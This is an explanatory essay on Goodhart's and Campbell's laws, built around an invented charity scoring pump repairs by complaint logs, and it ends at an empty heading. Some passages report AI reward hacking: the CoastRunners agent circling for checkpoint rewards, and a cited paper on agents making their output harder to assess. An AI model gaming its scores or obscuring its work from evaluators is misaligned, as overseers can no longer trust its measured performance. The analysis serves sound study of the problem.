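# Goodhart's law in systems that judge events by their effects

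## What does it mean to judge an event by its effects?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who presented a version of it at a conference in 1975. It now comes up in discussions of schools, policing, scientific publishing and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

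Goodhart's law applies to many kinds of measures, and one common kind judges an event by its effects. When a judge cannot directly observe some property of an event, they infer it from how much changed as a result and how long the change lasted. A rule that scores events this way is an effects criterion. Universities use one when they count a paper's citations, and AI developers use one when they reward a system for the result it reaches. Some effects criteria instead penalize actions that cause large changes, on the assumption that these are more likely to be harmful.

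### The village pumps

In an invented example, a charity pays crews to repair hand pumps in several hundred villages. Nobody in its office in the capital will ever watch a crew at work. The charity wants sound repairs, meaning that the pump will keep giving safe water for years under ordinary use. The office cannot see whether a repair is sound, but it has a log of complaints, which a clerk in each district records when villagers phone. So the charity scores each repair by two numbers from the log: the fall in complaints between the three months before the repair and the three months after, and the number of months until the next complaint.

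The charity is the judge, a crew is the actor, and a repair is the event. Soundness is the underlying property, which the judge cares about but cannot observe directly. The complaint score is the proxy, which the judge can observe and uses instead. The fall in complaints gives the size of the effect, or how much the event changed things compared with a baseline. The months of quiet give its persistence, or how long the change lasted. A baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the event, and the charity has picked one almost without noticing. By comparing "after" with "before", it assumes that an unrepaired pump would have kept drawing complaints at the old rate.

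Suppose pumps A and B each drew 12 complaints in the three months before their repairs. In the three months after, pump A drew none and pump B drew 5. Pump A's first complaint came eight months after its repair, and pump B's came within two weeks. The charity pays a bonus to the crew that repaired pump A and stops hiring the other crew. If the charity knows nothing else about the repairs, this is a sensible decision, because a repair that ends the complaints is more likely to be sound than one that doesn't.

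Such a score is appealing because someone who knows nothing about pumps can count complaints. The counts also put pumps in the hills and on the plain on the same scale. An auditor can check the figures against the log a year later without having seen the work or relying on the crew's word. An engineer's visit would be better evidence of whether a pump is sound, but it takes a day's travel per pump.

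*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that judges can hardly avoid proxies, for reasons that fit the charity well. Judges can't feasibly observe many of the things they care about. They also can't foresee every consequence of an action, so a measure fixed in advance will miss some of them. Finally, judges have to choose between options, and to rank them consistently (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), they need something that works like a single number, however many inputs go into it. An AI training algorithm likewise requires some coded measure of good performance, as the University of Bonn (2023) explained in an interview about the same paper.

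A less flattering explanation, from *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), is that people often choose a metric because the data are already available, even though what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. The charity, for example, had a complaint log before it thought of scoring anybody.

### Three gaps between the score and the property

The effect recorded in the judge's data may differ from the actual effect, and we can call the difference the recording gap. If the district clerk falls ill, the phone line goes down, or a crew chief persuades the clerk to file pump complaints under "roads", the log of pump complaints stays empty even though villagers complain as before. The error can also hurt a crew. If a diligent new clerk writes down every call, the next repair will look worse than it was.

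A second possibility is that complaints really do fall, but not because of the repair. This is the baseline gap. When the rains come, villagers drink from tanks and streams, so they use the pump less and complain about it less, whether or not anyone has repaired it. Complaints can also fall through regression to the mean. The charity sends crews to pumps that have just had three unusually bad months. Because complaints vary partly by chance, those pumps will on average get fewer complaints afterwards, even without a repair.

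People who evaluate public programmes have long worried about the baseline gap. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell began *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) by complaining that we often cannot tell whether a project had any impact, because so much else is changing at the same time. He also repeated rumours that some remedial school programmes admitted only the children with the lowest scores on a first test, so that regression to the mean would produce gains. Officials may not want to close the baseline gap. Campbell had observed in *Reforms as experiments* (1969) that a lack of truly comparable cases gives administrators more control over what gets said about the results.

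A little notation shows how recording errors and a wrong baseline add up. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the complaints in the log before and after the repair, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ the complaints that villagers actually made. Let $b$ be the number they would have made in the later period without the repair, which nobody can observe. Then

$$r_0 - r_1 = (b - c_1) + (c_0 - b) + [(c_1 - r_1) - (c_0 - r_0)]$$

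The left side is the charity's score for size. On the right, $b - c_1$ is the part due to the repair, $c_0 - b$ is the fall that would have come anyway, and the square bracket is the change in the number of complaints missing from the log. The pump that fell from 12 logged complaints to none scores 12. Its log may have been complete before the repair, but the clerk may have left out 4 complaints that villagers made in the first three months afterwards. If so, and if the rains alone would have brought the number to 7, then 3 of the 12 points are due to the repair, 5 to the rains and 4 to the missing complaints. The quiet period would also be shorter than the eight months in the log.

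Even a real effect caused by the event may not show the property, a problem called the property gap. Suppose the log is perfect and the charity has the baseline exactly right. A crew gets the water flowing again but leaves a crack in the well's lining that lets in dirty surface water. The repair ends the complaints, and because nobody can taste the dirty water, they don't return as long as the handle works. The effect is large and lasting, but the repair is unsound. Villagers complain about problems they notice, mostly with the flow, and a repair can be unsound in other ways.

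The property gap can also make good work look bad. A sound repair may attract so many people from neighbouring villages that calls about the queue raise the count.

Distinguishing the three helps because they need different remedies. A second clerk would narrow the recording gap, and leaving a set of similar pumps unrepaired for a season would narrow the baseline gap. Neither would help with the cracked lining, because there the charity had judged the effect correctly.

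### Effects as goals and effects as evidence

A property gap can arise only if the judge wants something other than the effect itself. A vaccination programme exists to prevent deaths, and preventing deaths is itself what the health ministry wants. Its staff can still miscount the deaths (the recording gap) or misjudge how many people would have died without the programme (the baseline gap). But if the programme did reduce deaths, there is no property gap.

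A university that counts citations usually wants good research and takes citations as a sign of it. But a poor paper can also receive many real citations because of its content.

The same number can be a goal for one judge and evidence for another. If the district office had hired the charity only to reduce phone calls, the fall in complaints would be the goal, and the cracked lining would be a separate problem. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the judge would still be satisfied with the effect after learning that the property was absent. The charity would not be satisfied with fewer complaints if it knew the lining was cracked.

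Effects that are purely goals are probably rarer than they seem. Every judge has to stop counting at some date, and the effects counted by then are often partly evidence of what comes later. A hospital that counts patients alive thirty days after surgery also wants them to be alive the year after. Manheim points out that the outcomes people want often arrive too late to measure, and that people may not understand well how the earlier outcomes they measure relate to the final ones. A cut-off date can therefore create a property gap in a case that seemed to have none.

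### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and "proxy failure"

Most of the trouble with the pumps so far arose without anyone reacting to the score. Rain fell, a clerk was ill, and a crack went unnoticed. Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are about a further step, what happens to a measure once people start to use it.

In the early 1970s, central banks began using monetary aggregates, which measure the total stock of money, to control inflation. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country picked the aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control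 purposes".

Goodhart meant the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" and claims no deeper analysis behind it. The evidence was thin. He grants that the upheavals of 1973 and 1974, including the oil shock, would have weakened such relationships anyway, so the argument depends on comparing the chosen aggregates with the rest. That comparison is also flawed, because the banks had picked the aggregates with the best records. Such records are usually partly luck, so some decline was to be expected even without any pressure.

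Campbell's law comes from the evaluation of public programmes. Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and the Public Affairs Center at Dartmouth College published it in December 1976. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, he wrote, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that people wanted it to track. One of his examples was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote and very few protected the census. Campbell thought this trust was justified because votes had always decided jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently.

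Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", but the anecdotes cover all three gaps:

- Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes solved, some departments left citizens' complaints unrecorded, or recorded them only after solving the case. No independent record existed to check against. This is the recording gap, and it is very nearly the charity's own problem.
- Staff at an employment office whose managers counted the people they placed in jobs concentrated on the easiest cases. Many of those people, one may guess, would have found work without help, which makes this a baseline gap.
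- In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to specific items on the final test. The scores rose, and rose because of the teaching, without the general learning that they were supposed to show: a property gap.

Campbell thought the tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost this value when the score became the aim.

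According to Manheim, Campbell's law describes participants exploiting a metric, while the closely related Goodhart's law describes an inference about a system breaking down because the rules had changed. Campbell's law covers a crew that bribes the clerk. Goodhart's covers a more general problem, which is that the charity learned to associate quiet pumps with sound repairs in years when nobody was earning money from quiet pumps. Goodhart adds that the authorities may also take part, since whoever sets a target often wants to show success and may overlook manipulation. For example, a charity that reports to donors has little reason to question an empty log.

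The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was adapting Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her paper, *‘Improving ratings’*, grew out of a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, and dealt with the spread of audit in British universities. Her sentence is catchier than the earlier versions but also cruder. Goodhart wrote "tend to", and Campbell's law describes a matter of degree, whereas "ceases to be" suggests that the measure is no longer good at all.

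John and colleagues proposed "proxy failure" as a common name for Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and many related ideas. They define it as a divergence between proxy and goal, which can be partial, and stress that pressure towards divergence does not guarantee that it happens. It can also happen without anyone intending it, and they find the same pattern in addiction and in peacocks' tails. Gaming, which is raising the score without improving the underlying property, is the most familiar cause of proxy failure but not the only one.

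In 1902, French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later, when the corpses became a nuisance, one cent for every tail. People handed in thousands of tails. Then live rats were seen without tails, and the city had presumably paid for them as dead. Other people bred rats for the bounty, and killing a farmed rat did not reduce the population that Hanoi would have had without the scheme. When the city ended the bounty, the breeders released their rats and the number of rats surged. The number of tails had stopped tracking progress toward the goal of fewer rats, and the scheme left the city further from that goal than before.

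Fernández-Dols (2024), a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the paper, rejects the term. In most cases, he argues, a proxy is meant to translate an abstract goal with many meanings into a single concrete measure, which is impossible, and its "success" depends on whether a social system is willing to keep up the illusion. This is a fair warning about goals like "quality" in education. It applies less to rats or cracked wells, where the goal is definite enough. Even a vague goal can support a comparison. People in Texarkana could see, without defining education, that scores had become worse evidence of it once the children had learned the answers in advance. The contractors defended themselves by denying that the scores were evidence of anything. They said the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test.

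## Why do effects become weaker evidence once the rule is known?

Before the charity paid bonuses, few complaints in the log were fairly good evidence of a sound repair, because hardly anyone had a reason to keep complaints down by other means. Although a sounder pump leads to fewer complaints, reducing complaints directly does nothing to improve the pump. In general, changing an effect directly does not change the property that causes it.

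A crew that hears about the bonus can give the office the fall in complaints it hopes to see without improving the well. The chief can persuade the clerk to misfile calls, so that the log shows fewer complaints even though people make just as many. He can also pack the handle with so much grease that a worn pump feels new for half a year, in which case complaints really do fall and nobody has lied.

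A quiet log then has two possible explanations, and nobody can tell from the log alone which is right. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) makes this precise by dividing the features a judge can observe into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and correlative ones, which are only associated with it. When people respond to a score built on correlative features, the cases at each score come to include both those that were always there and those that have moved there. Suppose that before the bonus, 90% of repairs scoring 10 were sound, and 50% of those scoring 7. If crews can push all the sevens up to 10, and there are as many sevens as tens, then only 70% of the repairs now scoring 10 are sound. A judge who kept the old figures and knows how crews respond can work out the 70%, but more logging won't show which of the tens used to be sevens.

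Features that cause a property can remain equally good evidence of it after the rule is known. If the charity could score care itself, and crews responded by taking more of it, a repair done with a given amount of care would be as likely to be sound as before, provided that care is unrelated to the other causes of soundness. An effects criterion lacks this advantage because it scores the results of a property rather than its causes.

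### Gaming and improvement

Crews might also respond to the bonus by doing better repairs, which is presumably what the charity wanted. Computer scientists call the study of such responses "strategic classification", and much of their early work treated every response as an attempt to cheat. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) formally distinguishes gaming from improvement.

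The running example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, an applicant who contributes more to get the job will also be better at it. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, the same applicant will have a longer list of contributions but no more skill. The company could see the same correlation among its past applicants in either case.

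The definition has two parts, a model of what people do and a model of what their actions cause. A person with features $x$ faces a scoring rule $f$ and can take an action $a$ at a cost $c(a;x)$. They choose the action that maximizes

$$f(x+a) - c(a;x)$$

and end up with the features $\Delta(x,f)$, their "best response" to the rule. Let $Y$ be the underlying property. For each person, let $Y_0$ be its value with the features they start with, and $Y_f$ its value once they have moved to $\Delta(x,f)$ while everything the features leave out, such as talent and luck, stays fixed. The improvement that the rule brings about is

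$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_f - Y_0\right]$$

$I(f)$ is the average change in the property when each person changes only the features they would change in response to the rule, and the consequences follow. Because each person's talent and luck are the same in both terms, the formula compares them with themselves and not with someone who happened to have better features from the start.

The rule incentivizes improvement if $I(f)$ is above zero, and gaming if $I(f)$ is zero (the property doesn't change) or negative (it gets worse). Because $I(f)$ is an average, a rule can count as incentivizing improvement even if many people game it. Miller and colleagues also give a version for individuals.

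### When real work makes the effect cheaper

It would be natural to conclude that a rule which scores only an effect can reward only gaming. This is wrong, as Miller and colleagues show with an example that has just three variables:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = Y + U_Z$$

The three $U$ terms are independent random influences, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In the pump example, $X$ is a crew's care in the repair, $Y$ is the soundness of the pump and $Z$ is the fall in complaints. Care makes pumps sounder, and sounder pumps lead to fewer complaints. The charity sees and scores only $Z$, and pays one unit of money for each unit of it.

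A crew can change its care by $a_x$ and the fall in complaints by $a_z$. Doing so costs

$$c(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_{11}a_x^2 + 2C_{12}a_x a_z + C_{22}a_z^2\right)$$

where the coefficients form a symmetric matrix $C$ with determinant 1. $C_{11}$ governs how quickly extra care becomes expensive, and $C_{22}$ does the same for extra quiet. The important coefficient is $C_{12}$. When it is negative, raising care and quiet together costs less than the sum of raising each alone.

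The crew maximizes $a_z - c(a)$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$C_{11}a_x + C_{12}a_z = 0, \qquad C_{12}a_x + C_{22}a_z = 1$$

and, because $C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2 = 1$, the solution is $a_x = -C_{12}$ and $a_z = C_{11}$. Soundness equals care plus luck, and the bonus doesn't affect luck, so soundness also changes by $-C_{12}$. That is the value of $I(f)$.

One detail makes the results easier to read. The quantity $a_z$ is the whole change in the score, including whatever extra care contributes. A unit of extra soundness would bring complaints down by one unit without further help, so the crew must get the remainder, $a_z - a_x$, by direct means such as the clerk or the grease. Three cost matrices, all with determinant 1, give three quite different outcomes:

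| What the crew faces | $C$ | Change in soundness | Change in score | Score obtained by direct means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk who charges for the figure he files | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| A clerk who charges for the calls he loses | $\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | +1 | +2 | 1 |
| A working day too short for both | $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | −1 | +2 | 3 |

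With the identity matrix, the price of a quiet log doesn't depend on how carefully the crew repairs pumps. The clerk charges a set sum for a given number of logged calls, however many he has to leave out to reach it. The crew therefore buys one unit of quiet and repairs pumps exactly as before.

If the clerk instead charges for each lost call, the crew doesn't have to pay for complaints that a sound pump prevents. The cost can be rewritten as $\tfrac{1}{2}[a_x^2 + (a_z - a_x)^2]$, where the first term is the cost of care and the second is the cost of direct means. Care is now worthwhile, and soundness rises by 1. But the crew still bribes the clerk, and half of its gain in score is false.

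With the short working day, the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}[a_x^2 + (a_x + a_z)^2]$. Time spent calming villagers and visiting the clerk leaves less time for the pump, so the crew takes less care and soundness falls by 1. That alone would lower the score by 1, so the crew needs three units of direct means to raise the score by 2.

The office can't tell the last two situations apart. In both, the score rises by 2 at a cost to the crew of 1, yet the pumps become sounder in one and less sound in the other. The sign of $C_{12}$ determines which happens, and that sign is a fact about the crews' working lives that no complaint log contains. In a related general result, Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a procedure for designing rules that bring improvement must have solved a non-trivial causal inference problem.

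So an effects criterion rewards real work when that work makes the effect easier to get. Economists call this relation complementarity. I would not read much into the particular numbers, which depend on assuming quadratic costs and a score with no upper limit. The dependence on $C_{12}$ is less sensitive to those assumptions, since people who want an effect will take more care if care makes it easier to get.

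### Who can produce the effect cheaply?

Every crew in the example responds to the bonus by the same amount, so all the scores rise, the crews keep their ranking, and the correlation between score and soundness stays at 0.82. The bonus has inflated the scores without making them less useful for comparing crews. In their account of proxy failure, John and colleagues note that some proxies may stay informative while they inflate.

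The evidence weakens when some crews can produce the effect more easily than others for reasons unrelated to soundness. Suppose half of the crews, good and bad alike, know the clerk well enough to add 2 to their scores, while the rest can add nothing. The correlation drops from 0.82 to 0.71. If the clerk's friends can add 6, it drops to 0.41, and the charity mostly learns which crews know the clerk.

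Differences in cost can also help the judge, as in the theory of costly signalling. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who would pay more for able workers but cannot observe ability. His model leaves out any effect of education on productivity, as the lecture slides *Signaling* point out. Employers can still learn something about ability from education, but only if it costs less for the more productive workers, a condition that the encyclopedia article *Signalling (economics)* calls critical.

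Suppose an employer pays graduates 30,000 dollars more over their first years. A degree costs an able applicant 20,000 dollars in fees, time and effort, and costs a less able one 40,000 because they need longer and struggle more. Only the able applicants enrol, so the degree identifies them even though it teaches them nothing. If a new college then lowers the total cost for less able applicants to 25,000 dollars, everyone enrols, and the degree no longer distinguishes the two groups. It is still expensive, but the extra pay now exceeds the cost for both.

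Spence's condition resembles the negative $C_{12}$ of the pump example, in that the property makes the signal cheaper. But a negative $C_{12}$ leads a crew to become more careful, whereas in Spence's model nobody becomes more able, and the cost difference only sorts people who already differed. This sorting can be wasteful. The able applicants above each spend 20,000 dollars to prove an ability they already had. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, concludes that a free market can produce too much information, because disclosing it may cost more than it is worth to society.

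Biologists have applied the same reasoning to animals. Many female birds and fish prefer males with red, orange or yellow colouring from carotenoid pigments, and one explanation, known as costly signalling, is that only fit males can produce much of it. But John and colleagues describe male fish that synthesize other pigments, which may be easier to produce, and male birds whose feathers have light-trapping structures that make them look more colourful without more pigment. Females can't always tell where the red comes from. How much costly signalling explains in nature is disputed. Many ecologists treat it as an established principle, while some critics call it an erroneous hypothesis. The pigments at least illustrate how such a signal can become weaker evidence of fitness when males have an easier way to produce it.

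### Four variants of Goodhart's law

A metric can fail for reasons other than crews deceiving a charity. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a metric can destroy its relationship with a goal, and adds that they often occur together.

The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law require only selection. In the regressional variant, a judge who picks the highest scores also selects for errors that happened to raise them. In the extremal variant, the judge selects scores so high that the relationship between score and goal observed in ordinary cases no longer holds. Both can happen without anyone manipulating the effects or the records of them. Their mathematics belongs with the question of when selecting for larger effects does harm.

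The causal variant occurs when the judge intervenes in the system instead of only choosing among cases. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three versions by where the judge intervenes.

- **On a shared cause of metric and goal.** Two school tests agree well, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. A teacher trains the whole class in test-taking. Scores on both tests may rise, but one source of their agreement has gone, so each now predicts the other less well. The pupils may be better off. The metric has just become a poorer guide to what the teacher should do next.
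- **On an intermediate step between goal and metric.** Soundness affects complaints mostly through the flow of water. If the charity fits every pump with a device that fixes the flow at a pleasant rate, complaints will no longer depend on soundness. The wells are as good or bad as before.
- **On the metric itself.** A teacher changes the grades, or the charity tidies the log before its donors visit. If it tidies only some entries, the log becomes less useful rather than useless.

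Acting on a relationship can end it, even if the person acting understood it perfectly. For example, a planner uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and the windmills then slow the wind.

In the adversarial variant, other people with their own goals cause the damage. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant too, by whether the judge has offered those people an incentive.

Even without an incentive, an outsider can exploit a metric by anticipating how the judge will use it. The name for this case comes from Campbell's law, used in a narrower sense than Campbell's own. In the model, the judge's metric is the judge's goal plus an error, $M_R = G_R + X$. The outsider has a different goal, $G_A$, and selects for the product $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, which is high where $G_A$ coincides with an error that raises the judge's metric.

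A manufacturer that wants the charity to adopt its flimsy pump could sell it cheaply in villages where bad telephone lines make the logs look better than they should, and withhold it where the clerks are diligent. Flimsy pumps may then be no more common overall than before. But when the charity looks for its quietest villages in order to copy what they use, it will tend to find villages with bad telephone lines, and therefore the flimsy pump. The manufacturer doesn't need to bribe anyone or alter any records, because it has placed the pump where errors in the logs favour it, and the charity's search tends to select those villages.

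When the judge does offer an incentive, the result is called a "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The reward adds the judge's metric to the actor's existing goal, making the new goal $G_A + M_R$. The actor then looks for a cause of the metric that the judge never considered, often because it had never varied. Hanoi's rat farms are an example. Nobody had reason to farm rats for their tails before the bounty, so officials could not have learned from earlier observation that farming could produce tails.

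Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a cobra effect in which the actor only chooses which cases to take. A crew that may choose its own jobs can pick the pumps that had the worst recent quarter, knowing that some of them were just unlucky. Regression to the mean will then raise the crew's score, even though every entry in the log is true.

The boundaries between the variants are debatable. John and colleagues prefer two groups. Regressional and extremal failures are problems of inference, where the world doesn't change but the judge's search moves into a region where the proxy is worse. Causal and adversarial failures are problems of control, where somebody changes the world. On this view, the adversarial variant is a special case of the causal one, since rewarding people is also an intervention. That seems logically right, but the separate label is useful in practice because a charity can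 decide to stop tidying its own log but can't make that decision for the crews.

Actors can also damage the evaluation itself. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a "Goodhart regime", where an AI agent shifts effort from unscored work to scored work, from a "Campbell regime", where the agent spends resources on making its output harder to assess. A crew that neglects a well's lining to polish the handle is in the Goodhart regime, and scoring the lining too would help. If the crew seals the wellhead so inspectors can't look inside, it is in the Campbell regime, and scoring the lining achieves little. The paper's claims about the Campbell regime are conjectures with supporting analysis, not proven results.

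### Gaming without anyone knowing the rule

Keeping the rule secret would stop a crew chief from calculating his best response to it, but gaming can still spread among crews that have never heard of the score.

Suppose one crew in ten has always packed its handles with grease because the founder liked the feel of it. The grease hides worn parts and keeps entries out of the log. Each year the charity rehires 75% of the crews that use grease and 50% of the others, and the rehired crews train the replacements in their own habits. The ratio of crews that use grease to crews that don't therefore grows by half each year. Crews that use grease make up 46% of the total after five years and 86% after ten. Although no crew has changed its methods, the charity's rehiring has spread a habit that it would have rejected if it had known what the habit did.

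*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) discusses a model of science by Smaldino and McElreath. They assumed that universities favour researchers who publish more, that successful researchers pass on their methods, and that there are always some methods that raise output but reduce rigour. The less rigorous methods came to dominate under most plausible circumstances, although nobody in the model changed their methods in response to incentives. The simulation shows that selection alone can degrade research methods, but it does not show how much of the degradation in actual laboratories is due to selection.

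Natural selection provides cases that involve no intent. In some marsupials, more young are born than the mother has teats. John and colleagues cite a 1920 observation of 18 newborn Virginia opossums competing for 13 teats. They suggest that the race to the teats screens newborns for quality, with speed as the proxy, and that newborns have evolved exceptionally strong forearms in response. On their account, an otherwise weak newborn with strong forearms can beat a healthier one that grew evenly. This is their own interpretation, and newborns would need strong forearms to haul themselves to the pouch even without any screening.

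In early pregnancy, mothers' bodies originally used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Primate and horse embryos now make a hormone that mimics it, and changes in that hormone's structure have made it last longer in the blood. The amount embryos produce and the amount mothers' bodies require appear to have risen together over many generations.

Gradient descent, the procedure behind most modern AI training, also needs no understanding of the rule. It changes a system's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the score at that point. In the pump example, suppose a crew starts at its ordinary level of care and such a procedure adjusts $a_x$ and $a_z$ uphill on $a_z - c(a)$. Because the payoff has a single peak, sufficiently small steps lead to $(-C_{12}, C_{11})$, the same point the chief chose by calculation. With the short working day,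 the procedure cuts care by 1, though nothing in it represents pumps, clerks or deceit.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) recounts a well-known case in which an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and collect rewards at checkpoints instead of finishing the race. The checkpoint rewards were meant to encourage progress along the course, but the agent could collect them by circling without making any progress.

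John and colleagues build their general account to cover all of these. They propose that pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions. The first is feedback, meaning that the proxy has consequences, through reward or selection, for whoever or whatever produces it. The second is that the system is complex enough for some causes of the proxy to be partly independent of the goal.

Some possible causes promote only the goal, some promote both the goal and the proxy, and some promote only the proxy. For the charity, these might be mending a hidden crack in the lining, replacing a worn valve, and bribing the clerk. The charity introduces its bonus to get more valves replaced, but the bonus also rewards bribery and doesn't reward mending the lining, so effort may shift from mending to bribery. In an old story with the same structure, the Lincoln Electric Company paid its typists by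 the keystroke, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key.

Feedback, by its nature, rewards every cause of the proxy, including the useless ones. John and colleagues also suggest that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal. This second claim is less certain, and they grant that nobody has rigorously tested it. The pump example is a reason for caution, because adding possible actions to a system can add complementary ones too.

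They also describe two things that can limit this pressure. Sometimes the proxy is so closely tied to the goal that no one can meet it without achieving the goal. Sometimes the judge is under pressure too. A firm that rewards its sales staff for worthless calls will lose money, and must either change the measure or go bankrupt. A charity whose donors never visit the village it serves faces much less pressure to change its measure.

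### Failure from whose point of view?

The word "failure" becomes harder to justify once John and colleagues' account extends to embryos and boats. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, objects that a failure is a mismatch between what happened and what somebody desired, and that John and colleagues have no general way to decide whose desires count. The same outcome can be a failure for one system and a success for another.

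Pernu proposes describing the situation in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. A controller uses a signal about a target's state to steer it. In an ordinary control problem, the target may be uncertain, but it has no controller of its own. In proxy failure it does, and it adjusts in reaction to the first controller, so two adaptive systems affect each other. Which of them is steering, and so whether the signal has failed, depends on the wider perspective from which one observes both. In Pernu's example of addiction, the brain's reward signals have gone wrong when judged by the addict's long-term plans, but the dopamine system considered by itself is working as it should.

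John and colleagues accept much of this in their reply. They say proxy failure is always relative to a particular choice of regulator, goal and agent, but they resist the idea that the more encompassing system's goal takes precedence. A market that makes money from addictive products encompasses its customers, and they see no reason to put its profits ahead of what the customers want for themselves. They also doubt that control theory gets rid of goals, since a controller's target state looks very much like one.

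Pernu is right about the word, and the same point applies to "gaming" and "improvement". $I(f)$ can't be computed until somebody chooses $Y$. If the district office wants only fewer phone calls, then greasing the handles is an improvement. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people normally apply the two labels from the standpoint of whoever runs the system, and they cite work arguing that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over the rules they are judged by. For example, a crew might persuade the clerk to stop logging complaints about the queue as complaints about the pump. This counts as gaming because it raises the crew's score without making any pump sounder, but it also makes the log more accurate.

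The objection applies much less to the claim that effects become weaker evidence, because whether quiet logs still go with sound pumps does not depend on anyone's sympathies. An engineer could visit fifty pumps with quiet logs from before the bonus and fifty from after it, and count the sound ones in each group. The charity, the crews and the clerk would all have to accept the same count.

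## When does selecting for larger measured effects do harm?

Even if the crews never hear about the score and repair pumps as before, the charity can still go wrong just by picking the highest scores. How far wrong it goes depends on how large the rare errors are and whether they are related to the pump's soundness.

Let $V$ be the soundness of a repair and $X$ everything else that moves its score, such as the weather and clerical slips. The score is $S = V + X$. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal with mean 0, and write $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ for their variances. To predict soundness from the score, we can look for the number $k$ that makes the remainder $V - kS$ unrelated to $S$:

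$$\mathrm{Cov}(V - kS,\, S) = \sigma_V^2 - k\,(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2) = 0$$

For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, s$$

If soundness has a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of 2, the fraction is 1/5, so a score of 5 predicts a soundness of 1. A charity that took the score at face value would expect five times as much. About 13% of repairs scoring 5 are worse than the average repair. But a score of 10 predicts a soundness of 2, so selecting for higher scores still helps, although the chosen repairs are on average less sound than their scores suggest. This is the mildest form of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

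### A few enormous errors

Now suppose the log is exactly right for 99 repairs in 100. For the other one, a faulty phone line kept redialling the office before the repair and the clerk logged every call, so the recorded fall in complaints is too large by 100. Soundness still has a standard deviation of 1 and never comes near 50, so a score above 50 shows only that the phone line was faulty. Phone lines are as likely to fail in villages with good repairs as in villages with bad ones, so the expected soundness of these repairs is 0, the average for all repairs.

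The result might be due simply to the amount of error, since the variance of the error has risen from 4 to 99. To test this, the table compares the faulty phone lines with a normal error of the same mean and variance. The score's correlation with soundness is 0.1 in both cases.

| The charity keeps repairs scoring above | Expected soundness, normal error | Expected soundness, rare error of 100 |
|---|---|---|
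| 0 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

With the normal error, the score is never very useful, but stricter selection always improves the result a little. With the rare error, mild selection works very well because the log is nearly always right, but the benefit falls sharply between cut-offs of 2 and 5. The charity could not have predicted this fall from the correlation, which is the same in both columns.

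The phone-line error can't exceed 100, so once scores pass 100, selecting for higher ones favors sounder repairs again. To score above 103, a repair needs both a faulty phone line and a soundness above 3. A heavy-tailed error has no maximum. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ goes to infinity for every positive $t$, which means that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

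*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post about selecting on a flawed measurement, explains why the tails of the distributions matter. Among normally distributed values more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are more than 5 above it. Very large values of $V$ or $X$ are so rare that a very large sum most likely comes from fairly large values of both. With heavy tails, one enormous value is more likely than two fairly large ones. A very high score then comes almost entirely from the property or almost entirely from the error, and the judge needs to know which.

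### Whose tail is heavier?

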